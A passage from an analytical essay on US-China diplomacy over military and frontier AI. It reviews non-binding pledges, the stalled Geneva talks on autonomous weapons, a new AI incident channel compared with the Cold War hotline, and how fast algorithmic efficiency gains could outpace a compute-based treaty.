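None of these texts is binding. The Seoul blueprint says that humans should keep control over decisions on nuclear use, and China declined to endorse it two months before Xi accepted the same idea in his meeting with Biden. China was apparently willing to make the promise to another great power but not at a conference organized by American allies. The American position changed with the administration. Under Biden, the United States wrote its own declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty countries joined. Under Trump, it voted against the autonomous-weapons resolution, which 156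 countries supported, and did not join the 35 countries that signed the declaration in Spain.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the same convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so the United States, Russia or China can each block a result. Russia says that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States has also opposed a new treaty and preferred voluntary guidance. China says it would support a ban, but only on weapons that act without any human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be switched off, and learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so this ban would have little effect.

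Agreement has been easier on civilian AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote, an American one on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to develop AI. Each country supported the other's resolution. Both governments were already willing to do everything in these resolutions.

Multilateral talks would in any case be poorly suited to negotiating a limit on frontier algorithms. Only the United States and China lead in the technology, and giving Russia or dozens of other countries a veto over the text would make an already difficult agreement harder to reach. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on strategic missiles bilaterally for the same reason. The votes matter more as evidence of what the American, Chinese and Russian governments want, and so far all three want to keep their freedom of action.

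### What they have agreed, by kind

| Kind of result | What exists | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Geneva meeting (2024); AI dialogue (September 2026) | The dialogue has met at least once; the November round is unconfirmed |
| Channel | Line for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments announced it; no public rules for its use |
| Pledge on use | Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Both published it; no checks |
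| Pledge on use | Humans in major military decisions (November 2026) | An American official's account; no matching Chinese text |
| Limit on developing AI | None | Neither government has proposed one to the other in public |

So far the pessimists' main forecast has been right. More than three and a half years after Brands's column, there is still no AI arms control framework. The prediction that governments will accept rules only on particular uses looks even more accurate, since both pledges are of that kind and require little of either military.

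There is less evidence for the pessimists' reasons. Dodge and Hochberg think a treaty would fail because China would sign it and cheat, but this is untested because nobody has offered China a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse inspections that expose too much, but Washington and Beijing haven't discussed inspections in public. When the superpowers failed to ban multiple warheads in 1970, each had at least made a proposal. In AI the obstacle has come earlier, because the American president says he doesn't want development slowed.

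China's interest in an agreement is hard to judge. Xi has asked repeatedly for cooperation, and at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he called for shared rules and technical standards. A government risks nothing by asking for this if it expects the other side to refuse, much as the Soviet Union in 1946 called for a ban on bombs that only the United States had. Xi has not proposed any limit that would bind Chinese laboratories. His response to an American offer would show whether his calls for cooperation are sincere.

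Relations between the United States and China are probably good enough for more agreements of the kinds already reached. Trump and Xi meet often, and Bessent denies wanting to break off economic ties. Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to more while American forces were bombing a Soviet ally, but they had both decided to limit something, which Trump and Xi so far have not.

### The hotline and the nine years after it

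Commentators have compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline, which was much better defined. An annex to the June 1963 agreement specified a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio link through Tangier as backup. The hotline was working by the end of August, though no leader used it in a crisis until the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The AI channel may become as useful, but its operators will first need to know what to report.

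Nine years passed between the hotline and the first limits on strategic weapons. In that time the Soviet Union increased its long-range land-based missiles from around 100 to about 1,500. If AI diplomacy took as long, the first limits would come in 2035. If methods kept improving at the sixfold yearly rate of Ho and colleagues, they would by then need about ten million times less computation for the same result. At the older threefold rate, they would need about 20,000 times less. Progress may well slow before then, but a treaty written for today's data centres would be useless long before methods reached either figure.

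Negotiation took up only part of the nine years. For most of that time the Soviet Union was catching up and didn't want serious talks. Once the SALT talks opened in November 1969, they took two and a half years, and negotiators finished the partial test ban in twelve days once they had dropped the hardest part. With a decision from both leaders, an agreement on AI could come much faster than the Cold War average. But even in two and a half years of talks, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 88-fold at the sixfold rate.
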